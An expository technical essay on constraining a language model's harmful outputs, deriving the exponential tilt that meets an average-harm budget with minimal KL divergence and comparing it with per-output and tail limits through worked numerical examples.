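# Limiting a language model's expected harm by exponential tilting, and when to constrain each output instead

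## Language models as probability distributions, and three ways to limit harm

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. A chatbot draws its answers at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. Making the chatbot safer therefore means moving probability away from harmful text, and someone has to decide how much to move. One proposal caps the average harm and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the original. The distribution that does this is called the exponential tilt, which multiplies the original distribution by a factor that shrinks as harm grows. Other proposals cap the harm of every single answer, or of the worst few per cent of answers. Whether a given model counts as safe enough can depend on which cap is used.

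### From a prompt to a distribution over outputs

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the mechanics. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. The program draws a token, appends it and starts again, until it draws a special marker that ends the text. Write x for the prompt and y for a complete output with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Its probability is the product of the successive draws:

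p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(end|x, y)

A language model that only picks the next token still defines a probability distribution over whole outputs, and harm is usually a property of whole outputs. The reference model is the model before anyone makes it safer. We write its probability of output y given prompt x as p(y|x), or p(y) when the prompt is fixed.

An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that whether an output appears within a realistic number of tries is a better guide to what a model can do than whether the output is strictly possible. For harm the number of tries can be very large, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*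 (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that their developers had trained to be safe on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Some of that increase may come from the automatic judge, since a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if the model always refused.

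Fine-tuning, meaning further training, changes the numbers inside the network and with them the whole distribution. Alternatively, one can leave the network alone and change how the program samples, for instance by drawing several outputs and returning the one with the best score (best-of-N). The most familiar change of this sort is temperature, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so that a low T concentrates the draws on likely tokens and a high T spreads them out. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that applying the same power to the probabilities of whole outputs gives a different distribution. Exact sampling from that distribution is intractable. Similarly, if a target for limiting harm is defined over whole outputs, there is no efficient way to sample from it token by token.

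### Measuring harm, and measuring change

A harm score c(y) is a number that measures how bad an output y is, with higher scores for worse outputs. It may be a yes/no flag (1 for harmful, 0 otherwise) or a graded severity. Angell and colleagues use both. Their judge, a language model, grades each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count grades of 0.75 or higher as harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then trained a model on those labels and on rankings of answers to give safe answers scores below zero and unsafe ones scores above zero.

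Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the reference model has only three possible outputs. Output A is sound advice, with probability 0.90 and harm score 0. Output B recommends a caustic cleaner and forgets to mention gloves; it has probability 0.08 and score 0.5. Output C recommends mixing two products that together give off a toxic gas, with probability 0.02 and score 1. The expected value of the score is its average weighted by probability:

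0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06

The harm rate is the probability of a harmful output, which equals the expected value of the yes/no score. If only C counts as harmful, the harm rate is 0.02. The harm budget ε is the highest expected score we will accept. We set ε = 0.03 for the graded score, half its present expected value.

Plenty of distributions meet that budget. Halving the probabilities of B and C does it, and so does never saying anything but A. To choose among them one needs a measure of how far a new distribution q has moved from the reference p, and the usual choice is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

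KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs, and the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the halved version, with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the three terms are 0.0514, −0.0277 and −0.0069, which add up to 0.0167 nats. Saying only A costs ln(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats, about six times as much. (Halving isn't quite the cheapest way to reach 0.03. The exponential tilt gets there for 0.0154 nats, by taking proportionally more from C than from B.)

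KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. If q is p with C removed and the rest rescaled, KL(q‖p) is 0.020 nats, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because q gives zero probability to C, which p sometimes produces.

### Why stay near the reference model

The reference model's probabilities also encode its fluency and usefulness. A harm score doesn't measure grammar or whether the drain gets unblocked, so an empty answer does very well if we optimise the score alone. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) describes how earlier systems optimised for a reward drifted into text that scored well but read badly. To avoid this, the paper seeks the distribution that meets the requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the original, so that everything the requirements don't mention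 carries over.

There is some direct evidence that a model loses more ability the further it moves from the original. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model had forgotten. A quadratic curve in KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across language model runs, and for 96% in a toy image-classification network. When they trained the toy network on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot less than under any other method they tried, which makes the link less likely to be a coincidence of training methods.

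*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker correlation between KL divergence and lost performance, 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. However, its KL estimate used only 100 examples, and noise in the estimate weakens the correlation. Both studies also measured KL(p‖q), with the reference model first, whereas the tilt minimises KL(q‖p). The order matters in the drain example, where deleting C makes KL(p‖q) infinite even though the model loses only a recipe for toxic gas. The evidence therefore supports staying near the reference model in general, but it doesn't single out the divergence that the tilt minimises.

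*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a KL penalty on the whole distribution anchors a model to its reference's errors as well as its skills, and some training methods drop the penalty for that reason. Staying close to the reference also preserves as much of its harm as the budget allows. If the reference's expected harm exceeds the budget ε, the nearest distribution within budget has an expected harm of exactly ε, because reducing harm further would move it further from the reference.

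### Three limits

The average limit, or expected-value constraint, requires

E[c(y)] ≤ ε

where E stands for the expected value when y comes from the new distribution q. The per-output limit requires

c(y) ≤ τ for every y with q(y) > 0

for some threshold τ. The tail limit looks only at the worst share α of outputs, say the worst 2%, and caps their average score at some level κ:

CVaR_α(c) = (1/α) ∫ Q(u) du ≤ κ, with u running from 1 − α to 1

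Here Q(u) is the score that a fraction u of outputs stay at or below. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance. It equals the average score when α = 1 and approaches the worst output's score as α shrinks towards zero, so varying α moves the tail limit between the other two limits.

For the drain question, the limits compare as follows.

| | Reference | B and C halved | C deleted | Only A |
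|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, B, C | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.918, 0.082, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average harm | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Worst possible output | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 2% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| KL(q‖p), in nats | 0 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.105 |

Meeting one limit doesn't guarantee meeting the other. With ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.5, halving meets the average limit but violates the per-output limit, because the model still recommends the toxic mixture once in a hundred answers. Deleting C meets the per-output limit but exceeds the average limit, because the harm from all the missing gloves adds up.

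Most of this disagreement arises only when the harm score is graded. With a yes/no score, a ban on harmful outputs is an average limit with ε = 0. The tail limit also becomes a limit on the harm rate r. If r is below α, the worst α share of outputs has an average score of r/α, so capping that average at κ (below 1) caps r at κα. All three limits then cap the harm rate and differ only in how low they set the cap. Khalifa and colleagues use this to write requirements on each text and requirements on the whole distribution as expected values. In their example, every text must be about sport, which they call a pointwise constraint, and half of the texts must mention a female character, which they call a distributional one.

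The standard reference for limiting average harm is Dai and colleagues, who do so in a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, aim to keep every output under the harm threshold. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, argue for controlling the tail by comparing the full distribution of harm scores with the reference model's. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a corresponding method for rewards, in which training improves the lowest-rewarded share of responses.

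The camps are less firm than they sound, because researchers often choose whichever limit is more tractable. Dai's group first wrote down a limit on every response, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the original. Chittepu's group argued against relying on averages in March 2026, then published a new method for meeting an average limit in July.

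### One prompt or many

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. A deployed model receives many prompts, and "average harm" can then mean an average over the outputs to one prompt, or an average over prompts and outputs together. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour, and study separately how that chance varies from prompt to prompt. The usual budget in safe RLHF pools everything:

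E over prompts x of ( E over outputs y to x of c(x, y) ) ≤ ε

Pooling prompts can hide a high harm rate on a few of them. If the harm rate is zero for 99% of prompts and one half for the other 1%, the pooled rate is 0.5%. That is within a 1% budget, but anyone who sends one of the bad prompts gets a harmful answer half the time. Peng's group calls a related problem safety compensation. A tail limit on the pooled outputs would still reflect the bad prompts, because they produce the worst outputs. A per-output limit must hold for every prompt, so pooling doesn't affect it.

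A pooled average also depends on which prompts are in the pool and how they are worded. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate at about one in eight million, but at 0.28 for the worst rewording. This is an extreme example from a large set, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. Volume also matters, since a million prompts a day, each with a one-in-a-million harm rate, yield one harmful output a day on average and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the severity of the harm, which can range from failing to mention protective gloves to giving a working recipe for a weapon.

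Developers must also choose whether to apply a limit through training or sampling. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (July 2026) left a three-billion-parameter Llama model unchanged and used best-of-N sampling, choosing among its answers with a score that traded helpfulness against harm. This performed about as well as SafeDPO, which retrains the model, but Safe RLHF, another retraining method, had the best balance of helpfulness and harm. Retraining is expensive and may need repeating whenever the safety requirement changes, whereas best-of-N generates extra answers for every response. Which limit suits which kind of harm, and should a developer meet it by changing the model or by changing how the model is sampled?

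## The case for limiting the average: the exponential tilt

For a fixed prompt, the task is to find the distribution q that minimises KL(q‖p) subject to Σ q(y)c(y) ≤ ε and Σ q(y) = 1. The solution is a one-line formula with one unknown number, and its effect on the model is the main argument for limiting the average.

### Deriving the tilt

If the reference model's expected harm is already at or below ε, the solution is q = p, which meets the budget with the smallest possible divergence, zero. Otherwise, as explained above, the nearest distribution has expected harm exactly equal to ε.

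When the budget binds in this way, a Lagrange multiplier gives the answer. The method replaces the limit with a charge of λ for each unit of expected harm, then picks the charge that brings the harm down to ε. A further multiplier, ν, makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise becomes

L = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ) + λ( Σ q(y)c(y) − ε ) + ν( Σ q(y) − 1 )

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each q(y) is zero:

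ln( q(y) / p(y) ) + 1 + λc(y) + ν = 0

Solving for q(y) gives p(y) exp(−λc(y)) times exp(−1 − ν). That last factor is the same for every output, so it must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing it as 1/Z,

q(y) = p(y) exp(−λc(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp(−λc(y))

This is the exponential tilt, and Z, the normalising constant, is the average of the factor exp(−λc(y)) under the reference model.

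At λ = 0 the tilted distribution is the reference model. As λ grows, expected harm falls towards the lowest score that any output has, at a rate equal to the variance of c under q. Exactly one value of λ therefore gives any ε between that lowest score and the reference model's expected harm. In the drain example, where the budget is 0.03, λ is about 1.17. This reduces the weight on the caustic cleaner to 56% of its original value and the weight on the toxic mixture to 31%. After rescaling, the three probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.0065. With three outputs, we can find λ by solving a quadratic equation, but for a real language model we have to estimate it from samples.

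The multiplier λ must not be negative. If the original model's expected harm is already below the budget ε, solving for an expected harm of exactly ε gives a negative λ, and the tilted model is more harmful than the original. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, treat the reverse problem, where an average has to exceed a threshold. When they restrict the multiplier to non-negative values, the divergence is zero whenever the starting distribution already satisfies the constraint.

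### Why nothing else comes as close

A zero derivative only makes the tilt a candidate. A little algebra settles the matter. Let s be any other distribution. Since ln(q(y)/p(y)) equals −λc(y) − ln Z for every output,

KL(s‖p) = KL(s‖q) + KL(q‖p) + λ( ε − E_s[c] )

The last term is λ times the amount by which the expected harm under s falls below the budget, so it can't be negative if s is within budget. KL(s‖q) is positive unless s and q are the same distribution. The tilt q is therefore the unique distribution within budget that is closest to p.

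If s spends the budget exactly, the last term vanishes and what remains is the Pythagorean identity:

KL(s‖p) = KL(s‖q) + KL(q‖p)

It has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared length and the right angle at q. In the drain example, halving B and C meets the budget of 0.03 exactly. The halved version is 0.0167 nats from the reference model, the sum of its distance from the tilt (0.0013) and the tilt's distance from the reference model (0.0154). Saying only A uses none of the budget. Its distance from the reference model is 0.105 nats, made up of 0.055 for its distance from the tilt, 0.015 for the tilt's distance from the reference model and 0.035 for the unused budget.

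The identity also implies that if a cruder method produces a distribution s that meets the budget exactly, s diverges from the reference model by exactly KL(s‖q) more than the tilted distribution q does.

### A harm rate of 1% and a budget of 0.1%

Take a yes/no score and a reference model that gives a harmful output 1% of the time. The odds of harm are 1 to 99, and a budget of 0.1% requires odds of 1 to 999. The tilt multiplies the weight of every harmful output by exp(−λ) and leaves the weight of every safe one alone, so it multiplies the odds by exp(−λ). That factor has to be 99/999, or about 0.099, which makes λ about 2.31. After division by Z (about 0.991), each harmful output is exactly a tenth as likely as before and each safe output is 0.9% more likely. The divergence is

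0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ −0.0023 + 0.0090 = 0.0067 nats

The tilt reduces the probability of every harmful output by the same factor, so the mix of harmful outputs doesn't change. If a tenth of them were weapon instructions and the rest insults before the tilt, the same is true after it. The mix of safe outputs doesn't change either. This is because the KL divergence is the sum of three parts, which come from the change in the harm rate, any change in the mix of harmful outputs, and any change in the mix of safe ones. The limit applies only to the harm rate, so changing either mix would add divergence without helping to meet the limit.

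With a yes/no harm score, the tilt keeps the safe outputs in their original proportions to one another, which is what a developer wants. It does the same for the harmful outputs, which is less clearly desirable, because it reduces the probability of weapon instructions and insults by the same factor. Only a graded score would let the tilt reduce the weapon instructions more.

The same example gives a reason to measure closeness by KL(q‖p), with the new distribution first. Suppose someone draws 1,000 outputs from the reference model and, by luck, at most one is harmful. By Sanov's theorem, which Csiszár and Shields prove for finite sets of outcomes, the chance of such luck in n draws shrinks roughly as exp(−n KL(q‖p)), where q is the tilt. For 1,000 draws the formula gives about 1 in 840. The exact chance is about 1 in 2,100, because the theorem gives only the exponential rate. These lucky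 batches also look like draws from the tilt, with safe outputs in their usual proportions and the occasional harmful one drawn from the usual mix of harmful outputs. The tilt therefore describes what the reference model produces when, by chance, few of its outputs are harmful. That is a natural meaning for "least change", though it doesn't prove that users would notice this change less than some other.

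### From physics to statistics

Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Here, harm replaces energy, and λ corresponds to inverse temperature. Ben-Tal and Charnes, in *A Dual Optimization Framework for Some Problems of Information Theory and Statistics*, trace the solution for a single constraint on the mean to Khinchin's work on the mathematics of statistical mechanics.

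Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, justified the formula without relying on physics. Someone who knows only a system's average energy should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with that average, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The usual rules of statistical mechanics, starting with the calculation of Z, then follow as a matter of inference. According to the commentary *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, this result established that the entropies of thermodynamics and information theory come from the same logic. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so Jaynes's problem is the harm-budget problem with a reference model that gives every output the same probability.

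Solomon Kullback's 1959 book *Information Theory and Statistics* proposed minimising the divergence from any given starting distribution as a principle of statistical inference, and proved special cases of the results above. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszár, 1975) supplied the general theory without using Lagrange multipliers. It treats the nearest distribution as a projection, like the foot of a perpendicular dropped from a point to a plane. The nearest distribution is unique because KL divergence is curved, so if two distributions tied for nearest, their midpoint would be nearer still.

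Csiszár also showed that the Pythagorean identity weakens to an inequality for an arbitrary convex set of allowed distributions, with KL(s‖p) at least the sum of the other two terms. Even when all the requirements are on averages, the identity can fail if there are infinitely many of them, and Csiszár constructs an example on the interval from 0 to 1. Neither problem arises for a language model with a maximum output length and a handful of requirements, because the set of possible outputs is then finite.

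Jaynes's justification doesn't carry over to language models by itself, however, because it concerns what to believe when one knows only the average. A developer setting a harm budget is deciding how the model should behave, not filling in missing information about it. The reason to use the tilt in that case is that the reference model is worth preserving, and showing that requires evidence about the model.

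### Several requirements at once

Khalifa and colleagues brought the theory to language models in 2020. They describe each requirement by a feature φ(y), a number attached to an output, and a target for its average. Their central theorem, which they take from the work of Csiszár and Shields, is that whenever some distribution meets all the targets, exactly one of those distributions is nearest to the original model, and it has the form

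q(y) ∝ p(y) × 1[y is allowed] × exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y) )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The middle factor is 1 for outputs that some distribution meeting the targets could produce, and 0 for the rest. The multipliers can be positive or negative because each average must equal its target here, whereas a budget only sets an upper limit.

The middle factor lets one formula cover strict rules as well as proportions. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, every text must be about sport and half must mention a female character. A text about cooking gets probability zero, since no distribution that meets the sport requirement can include it. Suppose that a fifth of the original model's sports texts mention a female character. The odds of a mention must rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the exponential factor multiplies the weight of each such text by four relative to the others. If all the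 requirements are strict rules, the exponential factor drops out and the solution is the original model restricted to the texts that pass. Khalifa and colleagues add that a pure exponential can approximate any of these solutions as closely as desired, with some multipliers growing very large to stand in for the strict rules.

The same method can limit two faults at once. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to ordinary questions are harmful, 10% are needless refusals and 89% are good. Capping harm alone at 0.1% increases the probability of all other answers proportionally, so refusals rise from 10% to 10.1%. A developer who also wants refusals at no more than 5% adds a second multiplier. The multipliers are then λ ≈ 2.37 for harm and 0.76 for refusals. The harm multiplier was 2.31 without the refusal cap, so the developer can't set the two separately. The divergence rises from 0.0067 to 0.024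 nats, mostly because halving refusals shifts far more probability than reducing harm does.

Requirements can also be added one at a time. Csiszár proved that projecting onto the set of distributions that meet some exact requirements, and then projecting the result onto the smaller set that also meets some new ones, gives the same distribution as projecting onto the smaller set directly. The second projection must still enforce the original requirements, and their multipliers will generally change.

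### Adding a reward for helpfulness

So far the tilt only takes harm away. In practice developers train a model to become more helpful at the same time, which is the setting of Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. Let r(x, y) be a helpfulness reward, with higher values for answers that people prefer. The problem is then to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(q‖p), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ ε

The averages run over prompts as well as outputs, and β > 0 sets how strongly training holds the model to its reference. Charging λ per unit of harm turns this into ordinary training with the reward r − λc, and the same steps as before give the optimum:

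q(y|x) = p(y|x) exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) / Z(x)

With r = 0 and β = 1 this is the plain tilt. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula for any number of safety requirements. If some distribution satisfies every requirement by a margin, as the paper assumes, the tilt with the right λ solves the constrained problem exactly, though an arbitrary λ generally doesn't. Earlier methods, including that of Dai's group, alternate between adjusting the model and adjusting λ, which Huang and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and often unstable. They compute λ first and then train the model once. They also point out that one of the earlier methods doesn't keep λ at or above zero. A negative λ can push a model towards harm when it is already within the harm limit.

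Training for helpfulness alone would produce a model proportional to p(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and the constrained optimum is that model tilted by exp(−λc/β). Everything proved above therefore still holds with the helpfulness-trained model in place of the original reference. In particular, the remaining harmful outputs have the same relative probabilities as in the helpfulness-trained model, which favours outputs with higher reward. If two harmful answers were equally likely at the start, and the more detailed one earns one extra point of reward, then with β = 0.5 it ends up about seven times as likely as the other. A budget on the harm rate doesn't change that ratio. Unless the reward is low for harmful answers or the harm score is graded, the constrained model may therefore produce fewer harmful answers, but better written ones.

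The budget also needs a score with a fixed zero. People often build safety scores by asking which of two answers to a prompt is safer. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to that prompt fits these comparisons equally well, but it can change whether the average is under ε. Huang and colleagues therefore require the new model to beat the reference model's average safety by a stated margin, because any such shift cancels out of the difference. Dai's group can use an absolute budget because the crowdworkers' safety labels give its score a meaningful zero. The two constraints are mathematically equivalent for a given score, but a margin sets how much the new model must improve on the reference model, while an absolute budget sets the level it must meet.

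### The argument for an average limit

The main advantage of the exponential tilt is that it meets a developer's budget for expected harm with the smallest possible change to the reference model, measured by KL(q‖p). Even developers who never intend to build the tilt can compare other training methods and filters against this minimum.

The multiplier λ also gives the rate at which the minimum divergence rises as the budget shrinks. In the example above, cutting the budget from 0.1% to 0.09% adds about 0.00024 nats, close to λ times the cut of 0.0001. If the objective includes a helpfulness reward, λ is the number of points of reward (less the KL penalty) lost per unit reduction in expected harm, and a product team can argue about whether the next reduction is worth that loss. But λ measures only the effect on the model, not how badly the harm affects the person who suffers it. It also depends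 on the units of the score: doubling every harm score halves λ.

Setting a budget for expected harm is also safer than setting a fixed penalty. Many training methods subtract a fixed penalty for harm, which amounts to choosing λ in advance. The λ of 2.31 that reduces a 1% harm rate to 0.1% would reduce a 5% rate only to about 0.52%. A developer who reuses a penalty on a new model therefore doesn't know what harm rate will result, whereas a developer with a fixed budget has to adjust λ for each model to meet it.

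The last argument is that some faults exist only in the aggregate. A story about a male doctor harms nobody, but a model that almost never writes about a female one is biased, and no inspection of single stories would reveal it. Khalifa and colleagues developed their method with such biases in mind. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, apply the same idea to models of proteins, images and language. They note that the many fine-tuning methods that reward individual samples don't address this problem, because the requirement is on the distribution. Such a reward can still produce the right proportion if it is the right size and is combined with the KL penalty, and one of their own two methods computes the multipliers and then uses them as a reward of this kind. But someone has to specify the proportion to find the right size, and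 there is no way to specify it as a limit on each output.

This is the strongest argument for average limits, and it covers bias, refusal rates and the balance of viewpoints. It doesn't apply to a recipe for a nerve agent, which is harmful however rarely the model produces it. For harms of that kind, the case has to rest on the tilt changing the model less, which is a weaker argument. In the 1% example, removing harmful outputs altogether would change the model by about 0.0101 nats, against 0.0067 for the tilt. That difference is small, and a developer might reasonably prefer to accept the larger change.

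### What the budget guarantees

The tilt guarantees that the average of the score c is at most ε. This guarantee covers only harm that the score measures, and individual outputs can still be as bad as before. For a score between 0 and 1, it implies only a weak limit on bad outputs, which is that at most a fraction ε/t of them can score t or higher. In the drain example, a budget of 0.03 would by itself allow the toxic mixture in 3% of answers, more than the 2% in the reference model. The tilt does better than the budget requires, because it always lowers the probability of the highest-scoring outputs.

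With many prompts, the average is over the prompts that the developer used to set λ. The same λ applies to all of them, and only Z(x) varies. This meets a pooled budget with the least overall change to the model. If reducing harm took less change on some prompts than on others, the developer could reduce it more on those prompts and less on the rest, and meet the same budget with less change overall. But the worst prompts can still get harmful answers often. In the earlier example, where 1% of prompts get a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, a pooled budget of 0.1% only brings the rate on those prompts down to 10%, at λ ≈ 2.20. If such prompts become twice as common, the pooled rate doubles to 0.2% with no change to the model. For a yes/no score, the tilt at this λ divides the odds of harm by nine on every prompt, including new ones.

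Finally, the guarantee holds only for the exact tilt, which is hard to sample from. A network trained to imitate the tilt may not be able to match it. Smith and colleagues expect the gap to be small if the network is expressive enough, but even a small gap matters when the harm is rare. In the 1% example, a trained model only 0.001 nats from the tilt, by KL(s‖q), could have a harm rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the budget.

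## Finding the strength of the tilt from samples

The formula for the tilt leaves one number to find, λ. Finding it was easy with three possible outputs, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens, too many to sum over. Because Z and the expected harm are both averages, we can estimate them from a sample of the reference model's outputs. We then search for the λ at which the estimated harm equals the budget.

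### The dual function

For a single prompt, define the dual function

D(λ) = ln E_p[ exp(−λc(y)) ] + λε

where E_p is the average under the reference model, so the first term is ln Z. Differentiating once gives the slope:

D′(λ) = ε − E_p[ c(y) exp(−λc(y)) ] / E_p[ exp(−λc(y)) ] = ε − E_q[c]

The fraction is the expected harm under the tilt with that λ, so the slope is the budget minus the tilted expected harm. Differentiating again gives the curvature, which is the variance of the harm score under the tilt:

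D″(λ) = Var_q(c)

A variance is never negative, so D is convex. Its slope is zero at its lowest point, where the expected harm equals the budget. If the reference model is already within budget, the slope at λ = 0 is zero or positive, so the lowest point over λ ≥ 0 is at λ = 0. Minimising D over λ ≥ 0 therefore covers both cases.

Since the expected harm under the tilted distribution only falls as λ rises, we can find the λ that brings it to ε by bisection. If the expected harm is already at most ε at λ = 0, we use λ = 0. Otherwise, we double a positive trial value of λ until the expected harm drops below ε. We then test the midpoint of the interval, keep the half in which the expected harm crosses ε, and repeat. Twenty halvings shrink an interval of length 1 to about a millionth.

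The height of the curve also lets a developer estimate how much a budget will change the model before building anything. For any λ ≥ 0, every distribution within budget is at least −D(λ) nats from the reference model, and at the best λ this bound equals the tilt's divergence. In the drain example, D(1.17) is about −0.0154, which matches the 0.0154 nats found earlier.

### Replacing the average with a sample

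Draw N outputs y₁, …, y_N from the reference model and score each one. These outputs and their scores are the calibration set. For a trial λ, give each output the weight wᵢ = exp(−λc(yᵢ)) and estimate the tilted harm by

E_q[c] ≈ Σ wᵢ c(yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

This is self-normalised importance weighting. The exact importance weight, which corrects for drawing from p instead of q, is q(y)/p(y) = exp(−λc(y))/Z. We don't know Z, but it is the same for every output, so dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it. The model's probabilities p(y) cancel as well, so the method works even for a model that returns only text. We can use the same sample for every λ and every budget. Nearly all the work is in drawing and scoring the outputs.

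Khalifa and colleagues set their multipliers with their Algorithm 1, which draws a batch from the original model, weights each text by the exponential factor and computes the weighted average of each feature. It then adjusts the multipliers by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between these averages and their targets, stopping when that distance falls below 0.01.

With one requirement, that rule permits an error of 0.1 in the average. One target was to raise the share of biographies about women from about 7% to 50%, and a multiplier that gave 41% would have passed. The trained model reached about 36%. The loose tolerance may account for some of the shortfall, but training also fell short on strict rules that need no multiplier.

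For harm rates near 0.1%, the tolerance is far too loose. Suppose the reference model's harm rate is 1% and the budget is 0.1%. At λ = 0 the squared error is 0.009², or 0.000081, so the search would stop before its first step and leave the harm rate at ten times the budget. A tolerance relative to the budget, say 5% of ε, would avoid this.

Even with a tighter tolerance, the squared error is hard to minimize when harm is rare, because it is very flat. The size of its slope is twice the error times the variance of the score. In the same example, that is about 0.00018 at λ = 0, while the dual function's slope there is 0.009, about fifty times steeper. With several requirements, the squared error may also be nonconvex.

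Smith and colleagues work with the dual function directly. For a statistic h(y) with target average h*, they choose the α that maximises

αh* − ln( (1/N) Σ exp(αh(yᵢ)) )

With h = c, h* = ε and α = −λ, this expression is the negative of the sample version of D. The expression is concave, so standard solvers find its maximum reliably. A harm budget also requires λ ≥ 0.

For a yes/no score no search is necessary. If a fraction r̂ of the sampled outputs is harmful, the estimate is

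λ̂ = ln( r̂(1 − ε) / ((1 − r̂)ε) )

or zero if r̂ is already at or below ε. Smith and colleagues also work out the standard error of this estimate in large samples, which is 1/√(N r(1 − r)) for a true harm rate r. That is roughly one over the square root of the number of harmful outputs in the sample. With 10,000 draws and a 1% harm rate, there are about 100 harmful outputs and the standard error is 0.1. An error of 0.1 in λ changes a small harm rate by about 10%, so a model aimed at 0.1% would typically land between 0.09% and 0.11%, and rarer harms need larger samples for the same accuracy.

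### Ten scores by hand

Suppose ten outputs to one prompt have the scores

0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0

Their average is 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. Seven outputs have score 0 and keep a weight of 1 whatever λ is. The two with score 0.5 each have weight exp(−λ/2), and the one with score 1 has weight exp(−λ). The tilted average is therefore

( exp(−λ/2) + exp(−λ) ) / ( 7 + 2 exp(−λ/2) + exp(−λ) )

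| λ | Weight of each 0.5 | Weight of the 1 | Sum of all weights | Tilted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 8.581 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 7.871 | 0.064 |
| 1.5 | 0.472 | 0.223 | 8.168 | 0.085 |
| 1.25 | 0.535 | 0.287 | 8.357 | 0.098 |
| 1.125 | 0.570 | 0.325 | 8.464 | 0.106 |
| 1.221 | 0.543 | 0.295 | 8.381 | 0.100 |

The average is too high at λ = 1 and within budget at λ = 2, so the answer lies between them. Each of the next three rows halves the interval, and further halving converges to λ = 1.221. The estimated divergence is −D(1.221), or about 0.055 nats.

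Newton's method also uses the curvature and converges faster. At λ = 0 the slope is −0.1 and the variance of the scores is 0.11, so the first step moves λ to 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. The next two steps give 1.195 and 1.221.

Ten outputs are far too few in practice. If the output with score 1 had scored 0, the sample average would have been exactly 0.1 and λ would have been 0, which leaves the model unchanged. If one of the outputs with score 0 had scored 1 instead, λ would have been 1.85.

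### When no finite multiplier exists

Reweighting can only produce averages between the lowest and the highest score in the sample. If the lowest of the ten scores had been 0.25, no λ could have brought the average down to 0.1, even if the model also had safer outputs that the sample missed. No finite λ can meet a budget equal to the lowest score either. With a budget of 0, the tilted average of the ten scores above approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. Khalifa and colleagues face this problem when they impose strict rules, and they cap the multiplier at a large value. The cap has little effect, since at λ = 20 an output with score 1 keeps only two billionths of its weight.

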